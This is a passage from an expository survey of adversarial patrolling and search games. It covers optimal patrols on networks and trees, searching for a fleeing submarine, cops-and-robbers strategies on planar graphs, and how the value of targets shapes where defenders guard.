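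The same reasoning applies to open country, where the defender detects an attack within a radius $r$. *Continuous Patrolling and Hiding Games* gives an upper bound of $(2rm + \pi r^2)/A$ on the probability of catching an attack, where $m$ is the distance the defender can travel during the attack and $A$ is the area to be guarded. A drone that sees one kilometre in every direction and can fly ten kilometres during an attack catches at most 23 per cent of attacks on a forest of 100 square kilometres.

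Most road networks have no tour that uses each road exactly once. For short attacks, *Continuous Patrolling Games* instead uses a tour that travels every road twice and never turns straight back, which always exists on a network without dead ends. Between two visits to the same point, the defender completes at least one circuit. If the attack time $m$ is no longer than the shortest circuit, the two visits are at least $m$ apart, so they catch different attacks. The tour has length $2L$ and the defender starts at a random point on it, so she catches the attacker with probability $2m/(2L) = m/L$.

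Dead ends lengthen the patroller's tour because she has to wait for a time $m$ at each one to protect it as well as she protects other points. With $l$ dead ends, the value for short attacks is $m/(L + lm/2)$. As before, the formula holds when $m$ is at most the length of the shortest circuit, where going to a dead end and back along its road also counts as a circuit.

Longer attacks can be harder to analyze. Suppose two towns are connected by three roads of length 1, and an attack takes time $m$. The value of the game, which is the probability that the patroller catches the attacker when both play optimally, is $m/3$ for $m$ up to 2. Once $m$ reaches 4, the patroller can always catch the attacker. At $m = 3$, *Continuous Patrolling and Hiding Games* shows only that the value is between 13/15 and 11/12.

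In *Optimal Patrolling Strategies for Trees and Complete Networks*, Bui and Lidbetter (2022) extended the known solution to longer attacks on networks in which a road connects every two towns. With four towns and six roads of length 1, the defender picks at random one of the three ways to split the towns into two pairs, ignores the road within each pair, and drives round the ring formed by the other four roads. Her ring includes any given road with probability 2/3, and she then catches an attack lasting $m$ units of time on that road with probability $m/4$, so her overall chance is $m/6$. This is the best possible for attacks of up to 4 units, whereas the tour that uses every road twice establishes this only up to 3. For $4 < m \le 6$, the best chance she can guarantee is strictly less than $m/6$.

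### One patrol for every tree

A tree is a network without circuits, such as a river system or a pipeline that only branches. A round trip of a tree travels each road once in each direction and takes time $2L$. It protects points near dead ends poorly, because its two visits to such a point come close together and the second catches few attacks that the first missed.

The ordinary round trip guards a point of the tree poorly if cutting the tree there leaves a smaller piece of length less than $m/2$, which the defender can tour and be back in less than $m$. These points lie towards the tips of the tree and form a set $E$ of total length $|E|$. *Continuous Patrolling Games* adds one extra tour of every connected section of $E$ to the round trip. If the section has length at least $m/2$, the defender tours it twice in succession. If it is shorter, she makes the second tour when the trip next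 brings her past.

She now visits every point at two times at least $m$ apart, in a tour of length $2(L+|E|)$. Starting at a random point of this tour, she catches any attack with probability at least

$$v = \frac{m}{L+|E|}.$$

For example, suppose four roads meet at a hub, two of length 6, one of length 2 and one of length 1, and an attack takes 6 units of time. Then $L$ is 15, and $E$ consists of the outer half of each long road and all of both short roads, a total length of 9. She drives to the end of one long road, halfway back, out to the end again and then back to the hub. Next she drives to the end of each short road and back, and repeats both trips. Finally, she drives the other long road the same way as the first.

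| Her patrol | Length of one tour | She can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Plain round trip | 30 | 1/5 |
| Every road twice, with a wait at each dead end | 54 | 2/9 |
| Round trip with extra tours of $E$ | 48 | 1/4 |

The attacker can limit her chance to 1/4 here, so the last patrol is optimal. *Continuous Patrolling Games* proved that this kind of patrol is optimal on trees where $E$ lies entirely on the dead-end roads and reaches a distance $m/2$ from each tip, and conjectured that it is optimal on every tree. An earlier conjecture, that the plain round trip is optimal whenever an attack lasts long enough for her to cross the tree by its longest path, is false. On a hub with roads of length 6, 1 and 1, the extra tours raise her chance from 7/16 to 7/15 for attacks of length 7.

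Bui and Lidbetter proved the conjecture by constructing an attack that works on all trees. The attacker starts at a random moment in a very long interval of length $T$. Outside $E$, he chooses points uniformly, with probability $1/(L+|E|)$ per unit of length. Each subtree in $E$ gets twice that probability per unit of length, but he places all of it at the subtree's dead ends. At each fork in a subtree, he divides the probability among the branches in proportion to their lengths.

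The proof shows that no way of spending her time earns more than $v/T$ per unit of time. Outside $E$ this follows from the uniform attack. Inside, suppose she enters a subtree, tours a part of it of length $z$ and leaves after a time $\delta$. She needs at least $2z$ for the driving, so she can wait at dead ends for at most $\delta - 2z$. The attacker chooses that part of the tree with probability at most $2z/(L+|E|)$, and her chance of catching him there is at most

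$$\frac{2z}{L+|E|}\cdot\frac{m+\delta-2z}{T} \;=\; \frac{v\,\delta}{T} \;-\; \frac{(\delta-2z)(m-2z)}{(L+|E|)\,T}.$$

Both brackets in the last term are nonnegative, because the drive takes at least $2z$ and each subtree has length at most $m/2$. So the visit contributes at most $v\delta/T$. Adding these bounds over all her visits gives $v$, plus a small amount for the beginning and end of the interval, which he can make as small as he likes by choosing a larger $T$.

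The result is useful in practice because the patrol is easy to work out from a map and the attack duration. The patroller must know that duration, since $E$ grows with $m$. The result also assumes that the attacker cannot see her. *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (2019) drops that assumption, which changes when he should attack. For networks that contain circuits, the game is still unsolved for many values of $m$.

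### Attacks without a fixed duration

Recent work relaxes the assumption of a single known attack duration. *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2025) gives each target its own duration and allows damage that grows until the defender arrives, as in a fire. Its defender has limited memory, but even a little memory can matter. Alpern and colleagues noted that a defender who chooses each step at random, but remembers which direction she came from, may do better on a ring than on a network where every two nodes are connected, because she is less likely to double back on the ring. In *Patrol Security Game* (2024), the attacker decides how long to stay. He collects a gain in every period and incurs a penalty if the defender catches him.

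*Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues, 2026) considers attacks that do harm until someone finds them, such as a hidden listening device. The defender wants to minimize the expected time to discovery at the worst-protected site. She may not notice an attack at once. While she searches site $i$, she finds an attack there at rate $\lambda_i$, so a full-time search would take $1/\lambda_i$ on average.

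If travel takes no time, the defender should divide her effort in fixed shares, with each site's share inversely proportional to its detection rate. The expected time to discovery is then $\sum_i 1/\lambda_i$ at every site. Suppose there are two sites, and a full-time search takes one hour on average at the first and half an hour at the second. She gives the first site 2/3 of her effort and finds an attack at either site in an hour and a half on average. The proportions are the same as for the ferry and the bridge, for a similar reason: she needs to spend more time where she searches less well. Steady effort also finds attacks sooner on average than the same amount of effort in bursts, because attacks that begin during a long absence take longer to find.

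Travel times make the problem much harder, because the defender can no longer be nearly everywhere at once. Mellor and colleagues study two practical patterns. In a simple cycle, she visits each site once per round. The best order is the shortest round trip, and if all detection rates are equal, she should search every site for the same time. In a sweep cycle, she works along a line and back. For sites in a line, the best sweep cycle always beats the best simple cycle. Going back and forth suits her better than it suits the defender on the border, because she can choose how long to search at each stop. Mellor and colleagues also construct examples in which other cycles do better than both patterns.

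## Staying near the attacker's starting points

In the patrolling game of Alpern and colleagues, the attacker appears at his target without walking there, so the defender cannot meet him on the way. If he has to walk, she can also shadow the start, meaning she keeps moving around the places where he may begin.

Černý and colleagues found this behaviour in games they solved by computer on one city map. When the attacker did not need to stop, the defender's equilibrium walks stayed near his starting nodes. When he had to stop to set up a bomb, on the same map and with the same target values, she went to the high-value targets instead.

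### One map, two games

The map is Lower Manhattan, with 87 nodes and 191 edges, and one step covers roughly the width of a city block. The game lasts 17 steps. Each node's value is a random whole number from 1 to 10. Neither side sees the other, and the defender catches the attacker if they are at the same node at the same step.

In the pursuit-evasion game, an attacker who avoids the defender until the end gains the value of the node where he finishes. In the bomb game, he has to stay at a node for a set-up time of two steps, and he gains the node's value when the bomb goes off. The defender can catch him on his way there or during the set-up, but not afterwards. In both games he gets nothing if she catches him, no matter when.

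The evidence is a figure of typical solutions, not a theorem. Černý and colleagues do not measure how much time the defender spends near the attacker's starting points. A zero-sum game can also have several optimal strategies, and a solver returns only one, so another equally good patrol might look different. The map is also slightly uncertain, because they call it a grid world in the text and Lower Manhattan in the caption. The caption is probably right, because they mention several starting nodes for the attacker in the text, and in the pursuit-evasion game on the artificial grid he has only one, in a corner.

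A more serious problem is that the two games differ in starting positions as well as set-up time. In the pursuit-evasion game, both players choose their first node from the same set. In the bomb game, the defender begins at a fixed node and the attacker chooses one of the nodes next to it. Sharing a node at the first step counts as a catch, so a defender who picks one of $k$ possible starts at random catches the attacker immediately with probability $1/k$. In the bomb game she has no such chance, and the attacker may have left his start by the time she reaches it. Her move towards the targets may therefore come partly from the change in her own starting place. A clean test would change only the set-up time.

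### Why the start may be the best place

Černý and colleagues attribute the move to the targets to the attacker's need to set up the bomb. They say little about why the defender otherwise stays near the starts. A natural explanation rests on five premises:

- The places where the attacker may start are known and few.
- The defender can get there in time.
- An early catch is worth as much as a late one.
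- The attacker's possible positions spread out as time passes.
- He does not have to stop anywhere later.

A defender who waits at one of the attacker's $k$ possible starts has a $1/k$ chance of catching him at the first step. With three starts she catches him there one time in three, but with thirty she would probably do better elsewhere. At the other extreme, the defender knows the start exactly. A submarine that torpedoes a ship reveals its position, and naval analysts call the burning ship a "flaming datum". The submarine then flees, and the searchers arrive some time later.

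This naval problem also shows how much it matters to get there in time. If the submarine can travel at speed $u$, then after a time $t$ it may be anywhere in a circle of area $\pi (ut)^2$. Suppose a searcher covers an area $a$ per unit of time, spread at random over the circle. Her chance of finding the submarine in a short interval is $a/(\pi u^2 t^2)$ times the length of the interval. If she arrives at time $\tau$ and searches until time $t$, adding up these chances gives the standard formula

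$$P(\text{detection}) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{a}{\pi u^2}\left(\frac{1}{\tau} - \frac{1}{t}\right)\right).$$

The sum inside the exponential never exceeds $a/(\pi u^2\tau)$, however long she searches, and it reaches half that bound by time $2\tau$.

Washburn (1980), in *Expanding Area Search Experiments*, tested the formula on officer-students at the Naval Postgraduate School, who steered a pursuer and an evader with joysticks on a screen. The pursuer always arrived after ten seconds and play stopped after sixty. The results were close to the formula in three of the four settings. In the fourth, with a slow pursuer who could see only a short way, the pursuers did clearly worse than it predicts. For one of the settings that fitted well, the formula gives these chances of detection by the end of the minute:

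| Pursuer arrives after | Chance of finding the evader |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 71% |
| 20 seconds | 39% |
| 30 seconds | 22% |

With a delay of 20 seconds, even a search that never ended would succeed only 52 per cent of the time.

Černý and colleagues also used a map of Bakhmut in Ukraine, where the defender cannot reach the attacker's starting points in time. The map has 721 nodes and 1,229 edges and is based on the front line of 2 March 2023. A Ukrainian supply run enters at one of two points in the west and tries to reach one of three places at the front, with a delay factor that rewards speed. The Russian forces are the defender. Although both entry points are known, the defender does not stay near them. The two sides begin so far apart that their early moves often make no difference, and both move towards the front, where they make the choices that affect the outcome.

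Bakhmut is a counterexample to any general rule that the defender should stay near the start. It violates two of the rule's premises, so it doesn't show which one matters most. The defender is too far away, and the attacker's possible positions don't keep spreading, because he has to finish at one of three places. Where routes converge like this, a minimum cut near the goal may be easier to guard than the start.

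How fast the attacker's possible positions multiply depends on the network. On an open street grid, if he can walk a block or wait at each step, he may be at any of 5 corners after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three. In a long corridor the numbers are only 3, 5 and 7, so a late start hurts the searcher much less. If she searches the corridor at random, as in the naval formula, she eventually finds him, because the stretch he may be in grows only in proportion to time.

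*The Diesel Submarine Flaming Datum Problem* (Hohzaki and Washburn, 2001) gives an exact solution for an example on a row of ten cells. The submarine starts in the first cell with 9 units of battery energy, and moving $d$ cells in one step uses $d^2$ units. The searcher gets nine looks, one per step, and divides one unit of effort among the cells each time. The payoff is the total effort that falls on the submarine's cell. There are 25,312 possible paths, and the submarine's best strategy uses about a fifth of them. The searcher can expect 1.493 detections in total, a third of them from her first two looks. The first look contributes 0.301 and the last only 0.118.

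This supports being near the start early, but gives much weaker support for staying there. In equilibrium, the searcher spreads her effort outwards as the submarine's possible positions spread. But she never abandons the first cell, because the submarine could wait there if she did. At the last look, that cell still gets 11 per cent of her effort, about as much as most of the others. One of Washburn's evaders happened on this tactic, returning to the centre and staying there while his opponent flew repeated spirals around him without finding him.

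Hohzaki and Washburn's searcher can also put effort into any cell at any time, but the defender in Manhattan has to walk. Once the attacker has had several steps to disperse, the defender's chance of meeting him in any one step is low wherever she goes. She then probably gives up little by staying near his starting points, and keeps him from lingering there. That would explain the patrols Černý and colleagues saw, but nobody has tested the idea on their map.

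In both games, an early catch is worth the same as a late one, because any catch reduces the attacker's gain to nothing. If he instead does damage for as long as he is free, an early catch is worth more, and the case for guarding near his starting points gets stronger. The case is weaker in a museum, where a thief at the entrance looks like any other visitor. A guard may let him pass, and can recognise him only once he starts to cut the painting from its frame.

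### Doors and rooms

A small model shows what a later stop does to the defender's choice, with everything else held fixed. The attacker enters a building through one of $k$ doors, at a moment that the defender knows. He goes straight to one of $n$ rooms that form a ring and has to stay there for $m$ periods, where $m$ is at most $n$. Every door leads to every room. The defender either watches one of the doors or spends the $m$ periods walking in the ring, from room to neighbouring room. The value of this game is

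$$V = \max\left(\frac{1}{k},\ \frac{m}{n}\right).$$

Whatever the attacker does, the defender catches him with probability $1/k$ if she watches a random door, and with probability $m/n$ if she walks round the ring from a random room, as in the ring of ten galleries. She picks the strategy with the larger probability.

He can keep her chance of catching him from exceeding the larger of $1/k$ and $m/n$ by choosing a door and a room at random, independently of each other. If she watches a door, she catches him with probability $1/k$. If she walks in the ring, her chance is at most $m/n$, the upper bound from the patrolling game. If she chooses between the two at random, her chance is an average of those two chances, so it cannot exceed the larger one.

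The defender gains nothing by randomising between the two jobs in the building, unlike randomising between the ferry and the bridge against the smuggler. Each job alone works against every plan the attacker has, so she needs to randomise only within a job, over which door to watch or which room to start in.

With three doors and twelve rooms, watching a door catches the attacker with probability 1/3, and walking the ring catches him with probability $m/12$, where $m$ is the number of periods the attack takes. The defender should watch a door if $m < 4$ and walk the ring if $m > 4$. The two are equally good at $m = 4$.

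If she can do both, she watches a door as he enters and then goes into the ring at once. He escapes only if he uses another door and also picks a room that she does not reach, so the value becomes

$$V = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)\left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right).$$

The same random choices as before prove this for both sides. For three doors and twelve rooms the chances of catching him are:

| Periods he must stay | Doors only | Ring only | A door, then the ring |
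|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 4/9 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 11/18 |
| 8 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 7/9 |

There is then no longer a point at which she should switch. She always begins at a door, because it costs her nothing. This changes if the ring is some distance from the doors. Suppose she needs $d$ periods to get there, with $d$ no larger than $m$, so that she can visit only $m-d$ rooms. Beginning at a door now gives her $1/k + (1-1/k)(m-d)/n$, against $m/n$ if she is in the ring from the start. The door comes out at least as good when

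$$m + (k-1)\,d \le n .$$

In the example, the condition is $m + 2d \le 12$. If the attack lasts six periods, the defender should start at a door when the walk takes less than three periods and go straight to the ring when it takes longer. If the walk takes as long as the attack, the condition becomes $km \le n$, which is the original rule for choosing between the two jobs.

Guarding the doors is less attractive if the defender may fail to recognise the attacker or does not know when he will come. If she recognises him at a door only with probability $p$, guarding the doors catches him with probability $p/k$. With $p = 1/2$, she should switch from the doors to the ring at $m = 2$ instead of $m = 4$. If she does not know when he will come, the formula for doing one job or the other still holds, because she can wait at a door or walk round the ring all night. But she can no longer do both without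 losing patrol time in the rooms each time she returns to the doors.

The model also suggests that the set-up time may not fully explain what happened in Manhattan. The attacker there is exposed at his target for three steps, including his arrival. If all 87 places were worth the same, he could choose one at random, and a patrol of the targets would catch him at most 3 times in 87. Watching the starting points would then be better unless there were more than 29 of them. A short stop is enough to draw the defender to the targets only if few of them are worth attacking. With values drawn from 1 to 10, about nine nodes on such a map should have the top value.

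### Following the attacker's image

Mathematicians also use the word "shadow" for a different strategy, unrelated to where the attacker starts. It comes from a game called cops and robbers, in which both sides see everything. The defenders choose their positions, the attacker then chooses his node, and the two sides alternate turns. On the defenders' turn, each of them may take one step or stay put, and the attacker has the same choice on his turn. The defenders win if one of them lands on his node. Neither side needs to randomise, and the question is how many defenders are needed to guarantee a catch.

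*A Game of Cops and Robbers* (Aigner and Fromme, 1984) proves the main tool, which is that a single defender can close off a whole shortest path. Let $P$ be a shortest path that begins at a node $s$. The attacker's image is the node of $P$ that is as far from $s$ as he is, or the far end of $P$ if his distance from $s$ is greater than the length of $P$.

Suppose a defender is standing on the attacker's image. Each step the attacker takes changes his distance from $s$ by at most one, so the image moves at most one node along $P$ and she can follow it. If he steps onto $P$, he lands on his own image, because the distance from $s$ along a shortest path is the true distance. She is then at most one step away and catches him on her next turn. To reach the image, she goes to $P$ and walks along it towards the image, which cannot move away faster than she approaches and has to stop at the end of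 the path.

The path has to be a shortest one, because otherwise the attacker could take a shortcut outside it and reach some node of the path before the defender.

In a ring of ten rooms, for example, a shortest path between two opposite rooms contains six rooms. One defender who follows the attacker's image on this path confines him to the other four, but can't catch him there without help. A second defender enters those four rooms from one end and drives him onto the path, where the first defender catches him.

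Aigner and Fromme used this to prove that three defenders are always enough on a planar network, one that can be drawn on paper without any edges crossing. The defenders keep the attacker inside a territory that shrinks until nothing is left, and they always hold its boundary with either a gate or a fence.

At a gate, one defender stands on a node $u$ that the attacker would have to pass to leave his territory. If only one node of the territory is next to $u$, the defender steps onto it and the territory shrinks. If there are several, the team finds a shortest path inside the territory between two of them. Another defender takes control of that path by following the attacker's image on it. The path and $u$ form a loop, which is a fence.

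A fence consists of two paths between the same two nodes, with one defender controlling each path. The paths form a loop, and because the network is planar, the attacker can't get from one side of it to the other without crossing it. The third defender is free. If another route joins the two end nodes through the attacker's territory, she takes control of a shortest one. This route divides the territory, and the part that contains him now lies behind a smaller fence made of the new route and pieces of the old paths. Two defenders can hold this fence, so one is free again. If no such route exists, the part of the territory that contains him is attached to the fence at only one node. The free defender goes to that node, which becomes a gate, and the other two can leave the fence.

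Every round removes at least one node from his territory, so the defenders catch him after finitely many rounds.

Some planar networks need all three defenders. The dodecahedron, for example, has 20 corners with three edges at each, and no circuit shorter than five edges. A single defender can therefore stand on or next to at most one of the three corners beside the attacker, so two defenders always leave him a safe corner to move to. According to *Topological directions in Cops and Robbers* (2017), sorting planar networks into those that need one, two and three defenders is an open problem. Aigner and Fromme showed that the number needed on non-planar networks can be arbitrarily large.

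González Hermosillo de la Maza and Mohar (2024), in *Guarding isometric subgraphs and Cops and Robber in planar graphs*, noticed that the defender often has several good positions, because she can guard the path from any node on it that is at least as close as the attacker to every node on the path. So she can sometimes stay where she is after he moves. They used this to prove that three defenders still win on every planar network if at most two of them may move in each turn. *The 2-Cops-Move Cop Number of Graphs on the Torus, Klein Bottle, and Projective Plane* (2026) applies the same idea to networks drawn on other surfaces.

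They also worked out which larger parts of a network one defender can guard in this way. For each node $x$ of the part, the defender must be at least as close to $x$ as the attacker is. This gives a set of allowed positions for each $x$, and she needs a position that lies in all of them. Any two of these sets overlap if distances inside the part are the same as in the whole network. She therefore needs a part in which such sets always share a common node when every two of them overlap. Trees have this property, but a ring of four or more nodes does not.

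The method requires the defender to see the attacker at every turn, since otherwise the defender doesn't know where the attacker's image is. It also requires edges that can be crossed in both directions. If edges are one-way, a single step can bring the attacker many steps closer to $s$, which moves his image many steps back along the path, and the defender may not be able to follow it. In *Cops and robbers on planar directed graphs*, Loh and Oh (2015) constructed a planar network of one-way edges where every node can be reached from every other, yet the attacker can evade three defenders forever.

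## How the worth of targets changes what is guarded

In most of the games so far, every place was worth the same to the attacker, so the defender only had to maximize her chance of catching him. When places differ in worth, what he gains if she misses him also matters. The target value $v_i$ is what he gains, and she loses, if he succeeds at place $i$. The value of the game is then his expected gain, which she wants to minimize.

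### The equalising rule

Suppose one guard watches one place each night and the attacker strikes at one place. If she watches place $i$ with probability $c_i$, he gains $(1-c_i)v_i$ there on average, and he picks the place where this is largest. As long as one place offers him more than the others she watches, she can lower his best gain by moving some of her time to it. She can do no better once all the places she watches offer him the same gain $u$:

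$$(1-c_i)\,v_i = u, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c_i = 1 - \frac{u}{v_i}.$$

If she watches $s$ places, these probabilities must add up to 1, which gives

$$u = \frac{s-1}{\sum 1/v_i},$$

with the sum over those $s$ places. A place worth less than $u$ needs no guard, because he would gain less there than elsewhere even if she never came. To find $s$, she ranks the places by value, works out $u$ for the top two, the top three and so on, and keeps the largest result. The attacker can always secure that much by confining himself to the same places.

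For example, a museum has a crown worth 10, a painting worth 5 and a manuscript worth 2, each in its own room. For the crown and the painting, $u$ is 1/(1/10 + 1/5), or 3.33. Adding the manuscript lowers $u$ to 2/(1/10 + 1/5 + 1/2), or 2.5. So the defender leaves the manuscript unguarded and watches the crown with probability 2/3 and the painting with probability 1/3.

| Her plan | His gain at the crown | At the painting | At the manuscript | Most he can gain |
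|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the crown | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Each room equally | 6.67 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 6.67 |
| In proportion to value | 4.12 | 3.53 | 1.76 | 4.12 |
| Equalising rule | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |

The thief's best strategy is to try for the crown with probability 1/3 and the painting with probability 2/3. If he tried for both equally often, the guard would save 5 on average by standing at the crown and only 2.5 by standing at the painting, so she would always stand at the crown and he would gain 2.5 on average. To prevent this, he has to make both posts equally useful to her, which means trying for the crown half as often as the painting. In general, his attack probabilities are inversely proportional to the targets' values.

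The thief steals the crown in 1/9 of all attacks and the painting in 4/9, so the museum loses the painting four times as often. Moving the guard towards the painting in response would still be a mistake, because the thief would switch to the crown. If the crown were worth 100, the guard would stand beside it 95 per cent of the time and the thief would try for it only once in 21 attacks.

With $k$ guards, $s-k$ replaces $s-1$ in the formula, as long as no place needs more than one guard. Two guards would cover the crown with probability 7/8, the painting with 3/4 and the manuscript with 3/8, and the thief's gain would fall to 1.25.

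### Neighbours and distances

The rule so far assumes that a guard can be anywhere. *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker--Defender Attrition Game* (2025) notes that such guards can achieve any coverage probabilities that add up to at most the number of guards. Limits on routes and schedules rule out some of these probabilities. Long attacks make more coverage possible, because one walk can then protect several places.

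Suppose the three rooms lie in a row and a theft takes two periods. A guard who paces between two neighbouring rooms protects both, but she cannot protect both end rooms. So the middle room is always safe, the coverage of the two end rooms adds up to 1, and the equalising rule applies only to the end rooms.

| Middle room | Her coverage of the end rooms | His expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscript | Crown 2/3, painting 1/3 | 3.33 |
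| Painting | Crown 5/6, manuscript 1/6 | 1.67 |
| Crown | Painting 5/7, manuscript 2/7 | 1.43 |

Moving the crown from the end of the row to the middle, where the manuscript was, cuts the thief's gain by more than half. A door between the end rooms would let the guard pace between any two rooms, and the thief's gain would be 1.25 whatever the order of the rooms. One walking guard would then do as well as two stationary guards. When the manuscript is in the middle, it is completely protected, although nobody would post a guard there just to protect it.

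A place may be too far away for the guard to reach. If she cannot get to the painting, the thief can always gain 5 there. She then needs to watch the crown only half the time, since that already lowers his gain from the crown to 5, and watching it longer would not reduce the most he can gain.

### A rich place comes within reach

The attacker's reach also matters. In Černý and colleagues' bomb game, the defender turned from the starting points to the high-value targets. They adapted that game to poaching in Minnewaska State Park in New York, using a map with 138 nodes and 201 edges. They placed four animal habitats at random in a diagonal band of the park and gave each a random score between 0 and 1. A node's value is the sum of the four scores, each divided by the node's distance from that habitat. A poacher chooses among several starting nodes and needs two steps of set-up to make a kill.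 The ranger starts from one fixed node. She can drive along some paved routes in a single step, but cannot catch him while driving.

When the game lasts 20 steps, the poacher favours the centre of the park and spreads his attacks over several nodes there. With 21 steps, he has just enough time to reach the node closest to a rich habitat in the upper left of the map. The equilibrium moves towards that node and becomes noticeably simpler, although the game is larger. The solver also ran faster on some of the larger games, which usually take longer to solve.

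The equalising rule alone would not predict this. A ranger who could be at any node at any time would spend nearly all her time at a very rich one, and the poacher would seldom go there. The likely explanation is that the ranger cannot reach the rich node in time. If so, the poacher has no reason to randomise, because he expects to gain more there than at any other node, even an unguarded one.

The formula for the values also contributes to the sudden shift. Dividing by the distance to a habitat makes a node's value grow without limit as that distance shrinks, so a node at distance 0.01 is worth 100 times as much as one at distance 1. Černý and colleagues repeated the experiment with values that fall off as $e^{-z}$, where $z$ is the distance, which makes the nearer node worth only 2.7 times as much. With this formula, the drop in running time disappeared, and so did most of the variation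 between runs. A planner who relies on such a model should therefore try both a longer horizon and a gentler fall-off before sending out rangers.

### When every place guards itself

Cities and airports often have no common defender. *Attack and interception in networks* (Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta, 2023) studies a game in which each node protects itself. The attacker picks a target and a route to it. Node $i$ picks the probability $x_i$ of intercepting an attack that reaches it, at a cost of $x_i^2/2$. It can also stop attacks passing through to other nodes, but it loses its value $b_i$, between 0 and 1, only if an attack on itself succeeds. The attacker and the nodes choose at the same time.

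With a single node, the attack is certain and the node's best choice is $x = b$. The attacker then gains $b(1-b)$, which is 0.25 for a target worth 0.5 but only 0.16 for one worth 0.8. Even in this simplest case, the attacker can gain less from a more valuable target.

With several nodes, the attacker sends every attack to one node $i$ only if two conditions hold. First, $b_i(1-b_i)$ is at least the value of every node he can reach without passing $i$. Second, no node he can reach only through $i$ is worth more than $i$. Since $b(1-b)$ never exceeds 1/4, the first condition requires every node he can reach without passing $i$ to be worth 1/4 or less. If either condition fails, he mixes. If no two nodes have the same value, the equilibrium is unique.

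When the attacker mixes, the equalising rule applies again. If he reaches node $i$ directly, the defender intercepts him there with probability $1 - U/b_i$, where $U$ is the attacker's expected gain. If he reaches $i$ through another target $k$, the defender intercepts him at $i$ with probability $1 - b_k/b_i$, which makes him indifferent between stopping at $k$ and going on to $i$.

The attacker's probabilities follow a different pattern from the thief's. In an example from an earlier version of the paper (Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta, 2021), a terrorist starts in Baghdad and the network consists of airline routes. Four cities in the Middle East are worth 0.60 to 0.63, Paris 0.70, London 0.71 and New York 0.80. The paper's equations give attack probabilities of about 30 per cent for New York, 22 for London, 19 for Paris and at most 11 for each of the others. (The probabilities printed in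 the paper differ slightly and do not satisfy its equations.) The museum's guard chooses between rooms, so a small probability of an attempt on the crown is enough to keep her guarding it. New York has to pay for each increase in its protection, so it keeps up its costly defence only if attacks on it are likely.

Adding a link can hurt the attacker. Suppose a road leads from his base through a town worth 0.25 to a city worth 0.80, and someone builds a bypass from the base straight to the city.

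| | Without the bypass | With the bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks aimed at the town | 0.115 | 0.128 |
| Chance that the town intercepts | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| Chance that the city intercepts | 0.688 | 0.698 |
| His expected gain | 0.2428 | 0.2420 |

The figures in the first column come from solving the equations of Bloch and colleagues, whose printed figures are slightly off but change in the same direction. Without the bypass, the town stops about 3 per cent of the attacks bound for the city. With it, all of them reach the city, so the city defends itself more heavily even though it is the target of a smaller share of attacks. The rest go to the town, which also guards itself better, and the attacker gains less at both places. He would do better if he could promise never to use the bypass, but nobody would believe him, because once the defences were in place he would take it to avoid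 the town's guards. Bloch and colleagues compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows all the traffic.

The attacker loses only 0.3 per cent in this example, so it shows that the effect exists, not that it is large. According to the 2021 version, a direct link from his base to a target he used to reach through another one hurts him when that target is worth more than twice the one on the way. The same threshold applies when the value of the last target on a line rises. Without the bypass, raising the city's value from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers his expected gain from 0.2486 to 0.2428.

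The results change when a single agency minimises the total loss, instead of each target defending itself. Suppose three towns on a line are worth 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. If each defends itself, the first intercepts 12 per cent of attacks and the attacker's expected gain is 0.44. An agency raises the first town's interception to 50 per cent, because its guards also protect the towns behind it, and the attacker's expected gain drops to 0.25. The three towns' total loss, including their spending, falls from 0.49 to 0.42, but the first town's own loss rises from 0.116 to 0.197, so it would need compensation to agree. The paradox of the bypass also disappears on such a line under an agency, since a new direct link never makes the attacker worse off as long as he sometimes attacks the first town.

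### Targets that differ in value and attack duration

A thief may need twenty minutes to break the crown's case but only five to cut the painting from its frame. Models that capture this difference give each target both a value and a penetration time (another name for the attack duration), as in *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018). *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (2015) scales the values so that a successful attack on target $t$ gives the attacker $\pi(t)$ and leaves the defender $1-\pi(t)$. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one.

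If travel takes no time and the attacker cannot see the defender, the equalising rule extends easily. Suppose she visits target $i$ at regular intervals of length $T_i$, beginning at a random moment. She catches an attack of duration $m_i$ with probability $m_i/T_i$, provided $m_i$ is no longer than the interval. Setting this equal to $1-u/v_i$ gives the number of visits per unit of time:

$$\frac{1}{T_i} = \frac{1}{m_i}\left(1 - \frac{u}{v_i}\right).$$

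If she can make $r$ visits per unit of time in total, then

$$u = \frac{\sum 1/m_i - r}{\sum 1/(v_i m_i)},$$

where the sums run over the targets she visits.

With six visits an hour, the museum guard can hold the thief to a gain of 3.33 at both the crown and the painting, the same as before. But she now visits the painting every 15 minutes and the crown only every 30, because an attack on the crown takes long enough that she can catch it with fewer visits. The thief, in turn, chooses the painting in eight attacks out of nine. Although the guard visits the painting twice as often as the crown, she is half as likely to catch an attack there.

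Travel times can break the rule when the attacker watches the defender. *A Stochastic Surveillance Stackelberg Game* (2023) lets each node have its own attack duration and points out that she has no chance of catching him at a node whose duration is shorter than the number of steps from the node furthest away, because he can wait until she is there before attacking. He then gains the target's full value, so the target needs a lock or a permanent guard if it is worth more than he could expect to gain elsewhere. If attacks last long enough for her to tour all the nodes, the values do not matter.

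In *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling* (Mellor and colleagues, 2022), the defender instead wants to discover attacks as soon as possible, and each target has its own cost. If an attack on target $i$ does damage at a rate $v_i$ until she finds it, and she searches equally well everywhere, she should divide her effort among the targets in proportion to $v_i$, though this was a poor plan for the museum. She can no longer leave the manuscript unguarded, because an attack there would go on for ever.

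### Where the values come from

Maps show a place's roads but not the worth of its targets. Researchers mostly can't get the values used in deployed patrol schedules, so many experiments assign them at random, as the Manhattan games did. In *GUARD*, Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025) instead built a set of benchmark games from public data.

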